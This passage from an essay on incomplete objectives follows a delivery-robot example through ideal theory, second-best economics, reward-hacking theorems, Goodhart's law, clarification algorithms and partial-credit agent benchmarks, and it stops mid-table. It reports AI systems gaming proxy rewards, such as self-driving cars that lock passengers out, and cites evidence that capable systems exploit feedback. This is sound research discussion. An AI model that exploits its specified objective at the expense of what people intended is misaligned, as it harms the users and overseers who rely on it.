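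Another difficulty arises after a mistake. Suppose the robot should have followed GGG but has already made its first trip by road. The only ideal sequence is no longer available, so the robot needs the best remaining sequence. Logicians handle such cases with conditional obligations, which depend on the best worlds among those where the mistake has happened. For the robot, that is LGG, with a score of 0.90. Finding it requires a ranking of worlds outside the ideal set.

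### The same ideal with opposite rankings

The ideal set doesn't determine that ranking. Let S be the deadline score, and let T be another satisfaction function that gives GGG a score of 1 and every other sequence a score of 1.7 minus its S score.

| Action sequences | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| GGG | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GGL | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| GLG, LGG | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GLL, LGL | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LLG | 0.80 | 0.90 |
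| LLL | 0.75 | 0.95 |

GGG is the only ideal sequence under both S and T, but the two functions rank the other sequences in opposite orders. If the owner allows at most one garden trip, GLL and LGL are best according to S, and LLL is best according to T. T might roughly fit a customer who accepts a trampled garden for a perfect delivery but otherwise wants the robot to stay out. It would be odd for her also to prefer LLG to GLL, since GLL causes the same damage and delivers more on time. Still, the ideal set does not rule out that preference.

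Sen makes a similar point about political philosophy. He argues that knowing which society is perfectly just is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing imperfect ones. His main target is John Rawls, but many other theories also start from the question of what a perfectly just society would be like.

Identifying the ideal state isn't necessary because comparing two things doesn't usually require a third. Nobody has to identify the perfect picture to judge a Picasso against a Dalí. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley.

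A description of a perfect society isn't sufficient for ranking imperfect ones, because they can fall short of it in different respects. One may restrict free speech, while another distributes income unfairly. Even two violations of liberty may involve different liberties. To rank the societies by their distance from perfection, we would need to decide how much each violation counts, and the description doesn't settle that. The robot's owner faces the same difficulty in comparing GGG, which falls short only on the garden, with LLL, which falls short only on the crates.

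Sen also compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with a version where everyone was insured but nothing else had changed. Neither is perfectly just, so someone who only sorts societies into "just" and "not just" puts them in the same category, the way a binary goal groups nine crates with none. Sen accepts that this is not an internal flaw in a theory of perfect justice, since its supporters may not want to grade societies at all.

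### Replies in defence of ideal theory

Valentini replies that a theory of perfect justice has other uses. If justice has a cut-off point, people need to know where it is to decide whether to keep reforming their society or preserve it as it is. Similarly, a dispatcher needs to know that the order is for ten crates, and not just that more crates are better, to recall the robot once it has delivered enough.

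She also thinks Sen's comparisons are too easy to show much. A society that arbitrarily arrests people is less just than an otherwise identical one that doesn't, but we don't need any theory to see that. We need theories for harder cases, such as whether a society with arbitrary arrests is worse than one where some citizens live in destitution.

Rawls's principles do help with some of these cases. They put basic liberties ahead of fair opportunity, and fair opportunity ahead of the distribution of wealth. They also compare economic arrangements by how well the worst-off do under each. Valentini concedes that the principles don't settle how to trade off one basic liberty against another, but she regards this as unfinished work, not a reason to abandon the approach.

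This is a good defence of Rawls, but it doesn't show that an ideal is enough to rank the alternatives to it. The comparisons come from the principles and their order of priority. Someone who knew only which societies satisfied all the principles couldn't work out that order, just as nobody could work out S from the fact that GGG is ideal.

Robeyns goes further in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) and argues that practical theories of justice require an account of perfect justice. She notes that, besides comparing pairs of societies, such theories must help people weigh principles against each other and consider whether one generation should make sacrifices so that later ones can live in a more just society. In the case of sacrifice, at least, it matters where the reforms lead, because a step that looks worse than staying put may be worthwhile if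 it opens the way to something much better.

### The theory of second best

When we know the ideal but can't reach it, copying as much of it as possible doesn't always give the best available result. It does for the deadline score. If the robot makes its first trip by road, copying the rest of GGG gives LGG, the best sequence still available. But suppose the customer who wants the first two trips to use the same route likes GG best, LL next, and mixed routes least. After a first trip by road, copying the rest of her ideal gives LG, which she likes less than LL.

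Economists know this problem from a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The economist Harry Johnson encouraged them to publish it, according to *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025).

In their model, someone chooses quantities x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> to make a score F as high as possible, within a limit on resources, Φ(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = 0. Let F<sub>i</sub> be how fast the score rises as quantity *i* increases, and Φ<sub>i</sub> how fast the use of resources rises. At the best point,

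F<sub>i</sub> / F<sub>n</sub> = Φ<sub>i</sub> / Φ<sub>n</sub> for every *i*

If this failed for some quantity, moving resources between it and quantity *n* would raise the score. Now suppose an obstacle prevents the condition from holding for quantity 1 and instead forces

F<sub>1</sub> / F<sub>n</sub> = k × Φ<sub>1</sub> / Φ<sub>n</sub>, with k ≠ 1

At the best point that remains, the other conditions generally fail as well. This is because changing quantity 2, for example, may affect F<sub>1</sub> or F<sub>n</sub> and so reduce the loss the obstacle causes. A small departure from the condition for quantity 2 causes almost no loss itself at first, so it is worth making.

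Transport prices are a standard example. Ideally, drivers and train passengers would pay the full cost of their journeys, including the delays they cause to others. If the government can't charge drivers for congestion, full-cost train fares will push some passengers onto crowded roads, so fares below cost may be better. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, which criticizes the theory, explains that removing one of several violations of the ideal conditions may bring no improvement, and that adding another may help.

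The argument depends on the quantities affecting each other. If the score and the use of resources are both sums with a separate term for each quantity, the conditions that link the unaffected quantities to each other still hold. The deadline score is such a sum up to its cap, so copying the rest of GGG works after a first trip by road.

*The Epistemology of Second Best* concludes that if we stop short of the ideal, it is unclear whether moving closer to it makes things better or worse, even by the criteria that define the ideal. The essay applies this to knowledge too, arguing that more information won't always lead to better decisions, even when that information is free.

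Others read the result more narrowly. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* stresses that it concerns ratios between quantities. It doesn't imply that the best available state must differ from the ideal in every quantity, a stronger claim that the philosopher David Wiens has shown to be false. *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation* adds that approximating an ideal can be defined in more than one way, and that the warning applies only to a specific definition. For example, LG is closer to GG than LL is if we count matching trips, but further if we go by the customer's preferences.

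In *Assessing ideal theories*, Wiens (2016) concludes that the theory of second best generally doesn't undermine the use of an ideal as a long-term target for reform, but does require people who use ideals this way to study causes and compare alternatives. In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, he extends the theory's mathematical model beyond economics to the choice of moral and political principles.

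Economists have also argued about what to do when nobody knows enough to find the second-best policy. Ng proposed that, under quite general conditions, it is best to satisfy the ideal conditions one at a time wherever possible. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects this, arguing that the effect of any one policy change depends on the context. On his view, the government can't assume full-cost train fares are right without looking at what drivers pay.

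### Goals as models of a wanted world

In February 2026, Ngo's *On Goal-Models* proposed describing goals in terms of an ideal state, without starting from a score. A *goal-model* is the same kind of thing as a world-model, but it represents how an agent wants the world to be rather than how the agent thinks it is.

The idea comes from predictive processing, a theory that treats beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do. Since both have the same form, we can talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, and moving towards the goal. Ngo thinks this distance and movement make no sense if a goal is only a utility function.

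His other reason is that utility functions are "global but shallow", while goal-models are "local but deep". A utility function has to cover every possible state, so it typically uses simple features that we can assess almost anywhere, such as the goods people consume or how well off they are. A goal-model can be far more detailed, like the cathedral builder's ideal, but only for situations close to the goal.

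Ngo also cares about how such a model arrives at its predictions. He says that describing it only by its output is like describing a parliament as something that produces laws and leaving out the bargaining. He suggests that a world-model may consist of many partial models that sometimes conflict. One existing formalism, the *probabilistic dependency graph*, allows such conflicts and can be used to find the overall set of probabilities that conflicts least with the parts. Ngo distrusts any single measure of conflict for the whole system and would prefer to resolve most conflicts locally, but he has no precise rule for doing so. This makes it hard to work out what a given goal-model recommends.

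He does suggest that people choose between goals by trying to maintain an identity, such as "I'm a good person", and picking goals that fit it. In the discussion below *On Goal-Models*, a reader asked where identities come from and what makes some preferable to others. The reply was that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that the process ultimately goes back to what the brain rewarded in the past. If so, something like a score still plays a part in how people acquire their ideals.

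Another reader compared goal-models to *decision transformers*, programs that learn from records of past behaviour to predict what an agent would do if it were going to reach a given outcome. They need no utility function and often work well, but they don't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose 90 out of 100 recorded robots chose route A and half of them succeeded, while the other 10 chose route B and nine of them succeeded. Of the 54 successful robots, 45 took route A. A program that predicts what a successful robot would do will usually choose A, even though B works far more often.

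These programs can also mistake correlation for cause. If operators sent robots through the garden only on dry days, the records may make the garden route look safer than it is. The reader noted that people make similar mistakes. A program also has to predict its own later actions, and the reader thought that fully solving this problem would amount to searching through possible trajectories, which can take a lot of computation.

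A more favourable comment was that a goal-model could help an agent repair its goals when it discovers that something it valued doesn't exist, because the model could include the reasons why its parts matter. Suppose the customer orders ten crates of a medicine that turns out not to work. An agent whose model includes the purpose of curing patients has a reason to order something else, which a score based on the number of crates wouldn't provide.

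The delivery robot's goal-model might represent ten crates delivered on time and an undamaged garden. No sequence achieves both, so the robot still has to decide how much lateness to accept to spare the garden. If its goal-model gave each trajectory a probability, the robot could choose the most probable one, but those probabilities would rank all eight sequences as a utility function does.

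## When the objective leaves something out

The robot's score counts crates but leaves out the garden. The *specified objective* is the one the robot receives, here the deadline score. The *intended objective* is what the customer wants, including what she didn't say. An *omitted feature*, such as the garden, is part of the intended objective but missing from the specified one.

Suppose the customer regards each garden trip as a loss of 0.15:

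intended value = deadline score − 0.15 × garden trips

| Action sequences | Deadline score | Garden trips | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGG | 1.00 | 3 | 0.55 |
| GGL | 0.95 | 2 | 0.65 |
| GLG, LGG | 0.90 | 2 | 0.60 |
| GLL, LGL | 0.85 | 1 | 0.70 |
| LLG | 0.80 | 1 | 0.65 |
| LLL | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

GGG is the only ideal sequence under the specified objective, and it has the lowest intended value. LLL has the lowest score and the highest intended value.

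### How a higher score uses up what it omits

The robot has only three trips, so it can raise its score only by carrying more on each, which requires going through the garden. Each garden trip adds 0.05 or 0.10 to the score. It also does damage that amounts to a loss of 0.15 for the customer, but the score doesn't include that loss. The robot therefore damages the garden whenever doing so raises its score, and it would make the third garden trip even if that added only 0.001.

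The score is still useful when the number of garden trips is fixed. For example, GLL beats LLG by 0.05 on both measures. "More crates on time" is a goal in Wellman and Doyle's "all else equal" sense, and problems arise when getting more crates changes something else.

The size of the omitted loss also matters, just as the weight on the garden mattered when measuring distance from the ideal point. If each garden trip caused the customer a loss of less than 0.05, GGG would be best on both measures.

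### A model with a shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete objective does unlimited harm. They draw on the economics of contracts, which can't cover every eventuality. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared AI designers with contract writers, since both have to turn what they want into terms that somebody can implement.

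In the model, a state consists of L features, each with a minimum value. A person's utility U is continuous and rises with every feature. The features share a limit, C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every feature, so increasing any feature uses up some of what is available. The person can't change the world herself, so she gives a robot an objective that covers only J < L of the features and is continuous and rises with each feature it includes. The robot then changes the state gradually, always within the limit, until its objective approaches the highest attainable value or grows without bound.

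If the state settles, every omitted feature must be at its floor. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the freed capacity to raise a scored one, and score higher on its objective. The floor might still be perfectly acceptable.

Their example is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Suppose the features start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the first two, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features equal 5. The system keeps shifting resources until the features are at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and utility falls to 14.1. The objective rises throughout,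 but the users end up worse off than when they started.

The main theorem says that the following two statements are equivalent:

- For every level u, the set of states within the limit that have a utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- For every level u, every objective of the kind described and every omitted feature, there is a number B such that, if the feature's floor is below B, full optimisation drives utility down to u or lower.

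The compactness condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, every incomplete objective can cause arbitrarily large harm, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

For a given level u, the allowed states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, so the robot's objective reaches a maximum on that set at some state s*. Lowering an omitted feature slightly from s* frees capacity to raise a scored feature, which increases the objective. If the omitted feature's floor is low enough, the new state is allowed, so the best score overall is higher than the best score among states with a utility of at least u. A robot that gets close enough to the best overall score must therefore be in a state with a utility below u.

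Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete objective that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least u. Other incomplete objectives may still do harm.

Two small cases show what the condition excludes. Suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 10 and the objective includes only x. If utility is also x + y, the robot can trade y for x forever and utility stays at 10. If utility is −e<sup>−x</sup> − e<sup>−y</sup>, extra x soon adds almost nothing, while each further loss of y lowers utility more than the last. Utility is about −0.01 when both are 5, and about −148 when x is 15 and y is −5.

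Diminishing returns of this kind guarantee the condition under some extra assumptions. U and C must each be a sum with a separate term for every feature, and each unit of any feature must use at least some minimum share of the limit. The utility gained per unit of the limit, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a feature's *sensitivity*, must never rise as the feature grows and must tend to zero.

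The theorem is less informative about bounded cases. The paper presents the recommendation system as an example that meets its conditions, but a sum of squares rises with a feature only while that feature is positive. With this limit and this objective, utility ends at 14.1 no matter how low the floors are. The delivery robot can't do unlimited harm either, because it has only three trips. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the loss is bounded.

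### Protecting the omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then analyse what could prevent the harm. For this, they also assume that U and C are smooth and that returns don't increase (U is concave and C is convex).

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any omitted feature. If the objective matches the person's utility when the omitted features keep their starting values, every gain in score is an equal gain in utility. For the delivery robot, this rule allows only the sequence LLL, which happens to be the best one. The rule is difficult to apply because the robot has to avoid changing a large set of features that nobody has listed for it.

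Another remedy is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot destroys much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in score before she can react, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. A guarantee is possible if the robot is "efficient", meaning that it lowers omitted features only as far as its gains require, and the person chooses the J features with the highest sensitivities for the objective. Any gain in that objective near the current state then also raises utility.

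At the start of the recommendation example, the sensitivities of revenue and engagement are 1/2, while those of diversity and well-being are 1/14, so scoring the first two is the right choice for a while. When all four features reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for them to notice and doesn't interfere with their ability to change the objective.

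Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each interval the person scores the features with the highest and lowest sensitivities, the robot holds all the others fixed, and the process converges to the best attainable state. But she has to know at every stage how much she cares about each feature relative to the resources it uses. In the recommendation example, the designers would have to judge well-being, which they left out because it is extremely hard to measure.

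### Unhackable proxies

An objective that stands in for another is called a *proxy*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what it would take for a proxy to be completely safe to improve. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected total never lowers the expected total of the true reward. Formally, two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if there are policies π and π′ such that

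J<sub>1</sub>(π) < J<sub>1</sub>(π′) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) > J<sub>2</sub>(π′)

where J<sub>1</sub> and J<sub>2</sub> are the expected totals under the two rewards. The deadline score is hackable with respect to the intended value, because switching from LLL to GGG raises one and lowers the other.

Some omissions pass this test. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable. One that also leaves out the bedroom is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy can also safely ignore differences in the rooms' values if they are small enough. Counting every room equally is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead,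 the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen.

A finite set of policies that don't all behave alike always has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. But agents can often choose actions at random, with any probabilities, which makes the set infinite. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every such policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. The same holds if the set includes only nearly deterministic policies, or only policies close to the best.

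The delivery robot shows how randomising causes this. Suppose the customer loses only 0.02 from each garden trip. The deadline score then ranks all eight sequences in the same order as the intended value, so no switch between two sequences can raise the score while lowering the intended value. Now suppose the robot chooses GGG with probability 0.59 and LLL with probability 0.41. This mixture has an expected score of 0.8975 and an expected intended value of 0.8621. Switching from the mixture to GLG counts as hacking because it raises the score to 0.90 but lowers the intended value to 0.86.

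The customer loses about 0.002 by that switch, which shows how strict the definition is. A robot that maximises the score would choose GGG anyway, which would also be the best sequence for her. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, which an agent is unlikely to come across.

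They nevertheless conclude that we can't guarantee a reward for a narrow task will never conflict with a person's broader values. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. That follows if we want a guarantee for every possible improvement, but it leaves open how much harm to expect from a particular proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability too restrictive and proposes a different test. The test starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the task. To count as a reasonable proxy, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

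Suppose the robot's designers watch a human driver who always makes one garden trip but varies when. The deadline score is then always 0.15 above the intended value, so the two correlate perfectly. If the three sequences are equally common, the driver's average intended value is about 0.68. A robot that maximises the score chooses GGG and gets an intended value of 0.55, which counts as hacking. The designers can't detect the problem from the driver's records because the omitted feature never varies in them.

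*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out this kind of hacking for the rewards its method repairs. Such a guarantee means performing at least as well as the reference policy, so its value depends on how good that policy is.

### How far to push a proxy

A proxy may help up to a point even if it is hackable. People often express this limit as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when a learning program should stop optimizing a proxy.

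Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits less. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Each reward function increases fastest in one direction in this space, and the angle between two such directions measures how much the rewards disagree. A program that improves the proxy reward starts by moving in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. When the program reaches a side of the shape, it must then move along that side, which may lower the true reward.

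Suppose the true uphill direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the program's current step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could be as much as φ + θ away from the true one. The true reward can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. The proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate, so the condition becomes

cos φ ≥ sin θ

If θ is 30 degrees, the program should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest rate. When the gains shrink steadily, stopping there gives the best worst-case result of any point on the path.

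Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even though most of the others would keep rising. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the true reward is further away than the designer thinks, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

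Even a small error in the reward can lead to the worst possible result. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a task in which an agent waits in a common state, passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, say 20, and then returns to the common state. A designer who confuses means with ends gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. If a round trip takes 100 steps, the agent earns an average of 0.21 per step under this proxy reward by making the trip, but 1 per step by staying on the stepping stone. It therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 at every step.

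Van Roy reports a theorem by Marklund, Infanger and himself that makes this precise. Suppose the designer mixes a fixed share, however small, of each state's future prospects into its reward. If the goal's reward is large enough and the wait for it long enough, the policy that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible average. The theorem covers only this example, so it shows that a slight error can be disastrous but not that it usually is.

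### When the gap can be extreme

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens when we select only the options with very high scores. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, they compare the goal with the gap between the measure and the goal. They find that over-optimising can be merely useless or actively harmful, depending on how often the gap is extreme.

Their analysis assumes that the gap is independent of the goal. In the delivery example it isn't, because garden trips affect both. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They write

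M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the gap, and study the average of G among options where M exceeds a high threshold m.

If G and ξ jointly follow bell curves, and G varies more than ξ, this average is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, raising the threshold by 10 raises the average goal by about 8. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". Among the very top options the measure says less and less about which is better, but choosing options with a higher score still pays. Across the robot's eight sequences, the gap has 4.5 times the variance of the intended value, so the condition fails. (Eight sequences don't form a bell curve either.)

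In their other case, the gap often takes extreme values, the goal does not, and large gaps tend to come with low values of the goal. Selecting for a very high measure then mostly selects for a large gap, so the average value of the goal falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when extreme gaps are rarer, because of how the gap and the goal are linked in this case. The way they depend on each other can therefore matter as much as how extreme the gap gets.

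Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply this work to general-purpose AI systems. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because doing so would require a mathematical description of what people want. They consider the harmful case a plausible default and conclude that developers need a principled way to limit optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback processes.

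The claim that the breaking point is unknown is well supported, but it is less clear that the harmful case is the default. The theorems cover only particular distributions, and if we don't know how extreme the gap can be, either outcome is possible. That uncertainty also makes it hard to say where the limit should be.

### When an omission does no harm

An omission is harmless if pursuing the score doesn't affect the omitted feature. If the garden route were a paved path around the flower beds, the robot could make three garden trips without any loss to the customer. The cleaning robot can safely ignore the kitchen if cleaning the other rooms doesn't make the kitchen dirtier or use up time it needs. But most tasks take time, space, energy or somebody's attention, so complete separation is probably uncommon. More often, an omission is safe because the effect is too small to outweigh the gain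 in score, as when the loss from a garden trip is less than 0.05.

A positive correlation helps only if it still holds for the options the agent chooses, and the human driver's perfect correlation did not. Limited options can protect the omitted feature more reliably. If somebody locks the garden gate, the robot has to choose LLL even though its objective is unchanged. An agent may also deliberately aim below the highest score, which limits how much it uses up other things.

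Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, argue that the danger depends on how a system learns. They imagine self-driving cars that learn on real roads from a reward for avoiding accidents, driving near the speed limit and moving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. When their passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive along the highway empty. The designers forgot to include in the reward that people should be able to use the cars.

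They call a system like this "strategic" because it changes the world while optimising its reward. They call a program "agnostic" if it learns from fixed data, because it doesn't change the world while optimising. In their view, a recommendation system that learns viewers' tastes and later leads to binge-watching belongs in the same category as farming that leads to methane emissions. The distinction is useful for finding systems that actively search for loopholes, but it doesn't show that other systems are harmless to their users. Also, a recommendation system that keeps learning from viewers it has already influenced is no longer working from fixed data.

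The frequencies researchers report come from artificial settings. Besides the 19.3% in the random environments, Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Neither group of settings is a representative sample of the objectives people write, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often an omission is safe in practice.

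### Asking the user

An agent that suspects its objective is incomplete can ask for clarification. Van Roy makes this point with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. The genie could have asked Midas whether he meant food too.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, turn this into an algorithm for binary goals. They define a specified goal as misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves it without achieving everything the user wants. In their example, a user asks for tea, and the nearest tea leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The user also suggests a plan that involves climbing a ladder to fetch better leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can work out what state the user expects the plan to produce. That state must include everything she wants, such as good tea, but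 it also includes details that don't matter to her, perhaps including the robot's use of the ladder.

If the robot can achieve every fact in the expected state in another way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, such as whether she would mind if it didn't use the ladder. It asks the questions that seem most informative first, judging this partly by which facts would explain why she suggested such a long plan. It stops when it has a plan that achieves everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't yet asked about, or when it finds that it can't achieve what she has confirmed. In the worst case it asks about every fact, so it always finds a suitable plan if one exists.

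On 25 standard planning problems, the algorithm needed no questions in 13 cases. In one planetary rover problem, it asked about 29 of 55 possible facts on average. It saved few questions in block-stacking problems, where it asked 6.4 out of a possible 7 in one case. The researchers made each specified goal incomplete by deleting one condition at random, and used the original goal to answer the questions. Real users may leave out several things or answer inconsistently. The method also assumes that the robot knows what the user believes about it, and that both describe the world with the same set of facts. It can't ask about anything outside that set.

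Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm would ask the delivery robot's customer the right question but couldn't make full use of her answer. Suppose she thinks the robot can carry four crates by road and suggests LLL, expecting twelve crates and an undamaged garden. The robot can't achieve this. The algorithm asks whether she would mind damage to the garden, and she says she would. Since the robot can't deliver ten crates without entering the garden, the algorithm reports that no plan exists. But LLL would have given her nine crates and an intact garden, with an intended value of 0.75.

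With a graded goal, the robot also has to find out roughly how much the garden matters, though it doesn't need the exact figure of 0.15. It can ask whether she would accept a garden trip to get one more crate on time, which is worth 0.10. If she says no, it should choose LLL. If she says yes, it can ask whether she would accept a garden trip to get an extra crate that arrives late, which is worth 0.05. It should choose GGG if she would and GGL if she wouldn't.

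## Partial credit in training and testing AI systems

The delivery robot could ask its customer what an extra crate was worth. In most training and testing of AI systems, a program scores thousands of attempts automatically and nobody is there to ask, so the developers have to decide in advance how much credit an unfinished task gets. Their decision affects how systems compare in tests. It also affects how a system behaves after training, because the system learns to do whatever raises its score.

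Many of these systems are built on *language models*, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. A *language-model agent* is a language model that can also act, for example by clicking buttons or running commands. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for comparing such systems.

### Progress rate

Early benchmarks for these agents mostly reported the *success rate*, the share of tasks completed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, objected that this treats an almost finished task and a barely started one as the same failure. On hard tasks, most models of the time had success rates near zero, so the measure hardly separated them. *AgentBoard* added a *progress rate*, which records the closest the agent has come to its goal so far:

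r<sub>t</sub> = max over i ≤ t of f(s<sub>i</sub>, g)

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the state after *i* actions, g is the goal, and f is a matching score from 0 to 1. In a spreadsheet task, f compares the cells with those of the finished table. Many tasks have no such direct comparison, so Ma and colleagues split them into K subgoals and used the share completed:

r<sub>t</sub> = max over i ≤ t of (f(s<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>1</sub>) + … + f(s<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>K</sub>)) / K

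where each f is now either 0 or 1. For example, putting a clean egg in the microwave has four subgoals: open the fridge, take an egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. For the rate to reach 1, a subgoal has to keep counting after the agent moves on, since the agent is no longer holding the egg once it is in the microwave.

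The progress rate is the maximum score an agent has reached so far, so it never falls, even if the agent later undoes some of its work. If the delivery robot brings eight crates and then carries four away, its progress rate stays at 0.8, although the customer has only four crates.

To check the measure, four people rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight tasks, without seeing the automatic scores. Their average rating correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every task. But the raters were also authors of the paper and had labelled the subgoals themselves, so they probably shared an idea of what counted as progress. They had also edited about 5% of the problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals. Otherwise, an agent could take a good route that wasn't on the list and get little credit.

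The progress rate separated some weak models better than the completion rate did. Over all nine tasks, Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b had completion rates of 3.9% and 2.1%, and progress rates of 24.6% and 18.9%. On the online shopping task, though, the progress rate separated models less well. GPT-4 and the much weaker Vicuna-13b had similar progress rates, 76.5% and 73.3%, but GPT-4 completed 39.0% of the tasks and Vicuna-13b 21.9%.

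The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. The larger of two CodeLlama models had a higher progress rate (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to produce the final "finish" action in tasks that involved tools.

### Success and partial scores on the same tasks

All of those models are now old, but current benchmarks still report both kinds of score. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the usual formulas. If task *i* gets a score s<sub>i</sub> from 0 to 1, the partial score is the average of all the s<sub>i</sub>, and the success rate is the share of tasks with s<sub>i</sub> = 1. Since every success scores 1, the two are linked:

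partial score = success rate + (1 − success rate) × average score of the failures

Anyone who has both figures can therefore work out how far the failed attempts got.

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents that direct one to three simulated robots in jobs such as sorting objects, making coffee and delivering things. Its partial score for each attempt, called "goal completion", is the share of required subgoals completed, and every attempt counts equally in the average. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, after the team trained it on examples of correct decisions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

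| Actions the job requires | Success rate (%) | Goal completion (%) | Average completion of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 72.73 | 80.35 | 28 |
| 16–30 | 39.32 | 66.58 | 45 |
| 31–45 | 32.35 | 52.65 | 30 |
| 46–65 | 29.95 | 53.37 | 33 |
| 66–90 | 21.93 | 37.18 | 20 |

For jobs of 46 to 65 actions, the success rate doesn't show that failed attempts got a third of the way on average. A goal completion score of 53% includes partial progress but doesn't show how the work was spread across jobs. The agent could have done about half of every job, which might be useless to everyone, or finished about half of the jobs and done nothing on the rest.

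Like any count of sub-goals, this one also depends on how the designers divide the work. If a user interrupts job X to have the robot do Y first, *MAGMA-Bench* splits X into the parts before and after the interruption. X then makes up two thirds of the score instead of half, although the work is the same.

Either average can hide large differences between kinds of task. Among jobs without unexpected events, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 67.6% of single-robot jobs and 11.4% of multi-robot jobs. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, completed 73.5% and 74.3%, respectively.

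*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), released in June 2026, tests agents on 108 pieces of computer work, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the score depends on which of them the final state meets, not on the order in which the agent met them. An agent that undoes its own work therefore loses the credit, which it would keep under *AgentBoard*'s running maximum. These are the results for the three models that could take several actions at once:

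| Model | Success rate (%) | Partial score (%) | Average score of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
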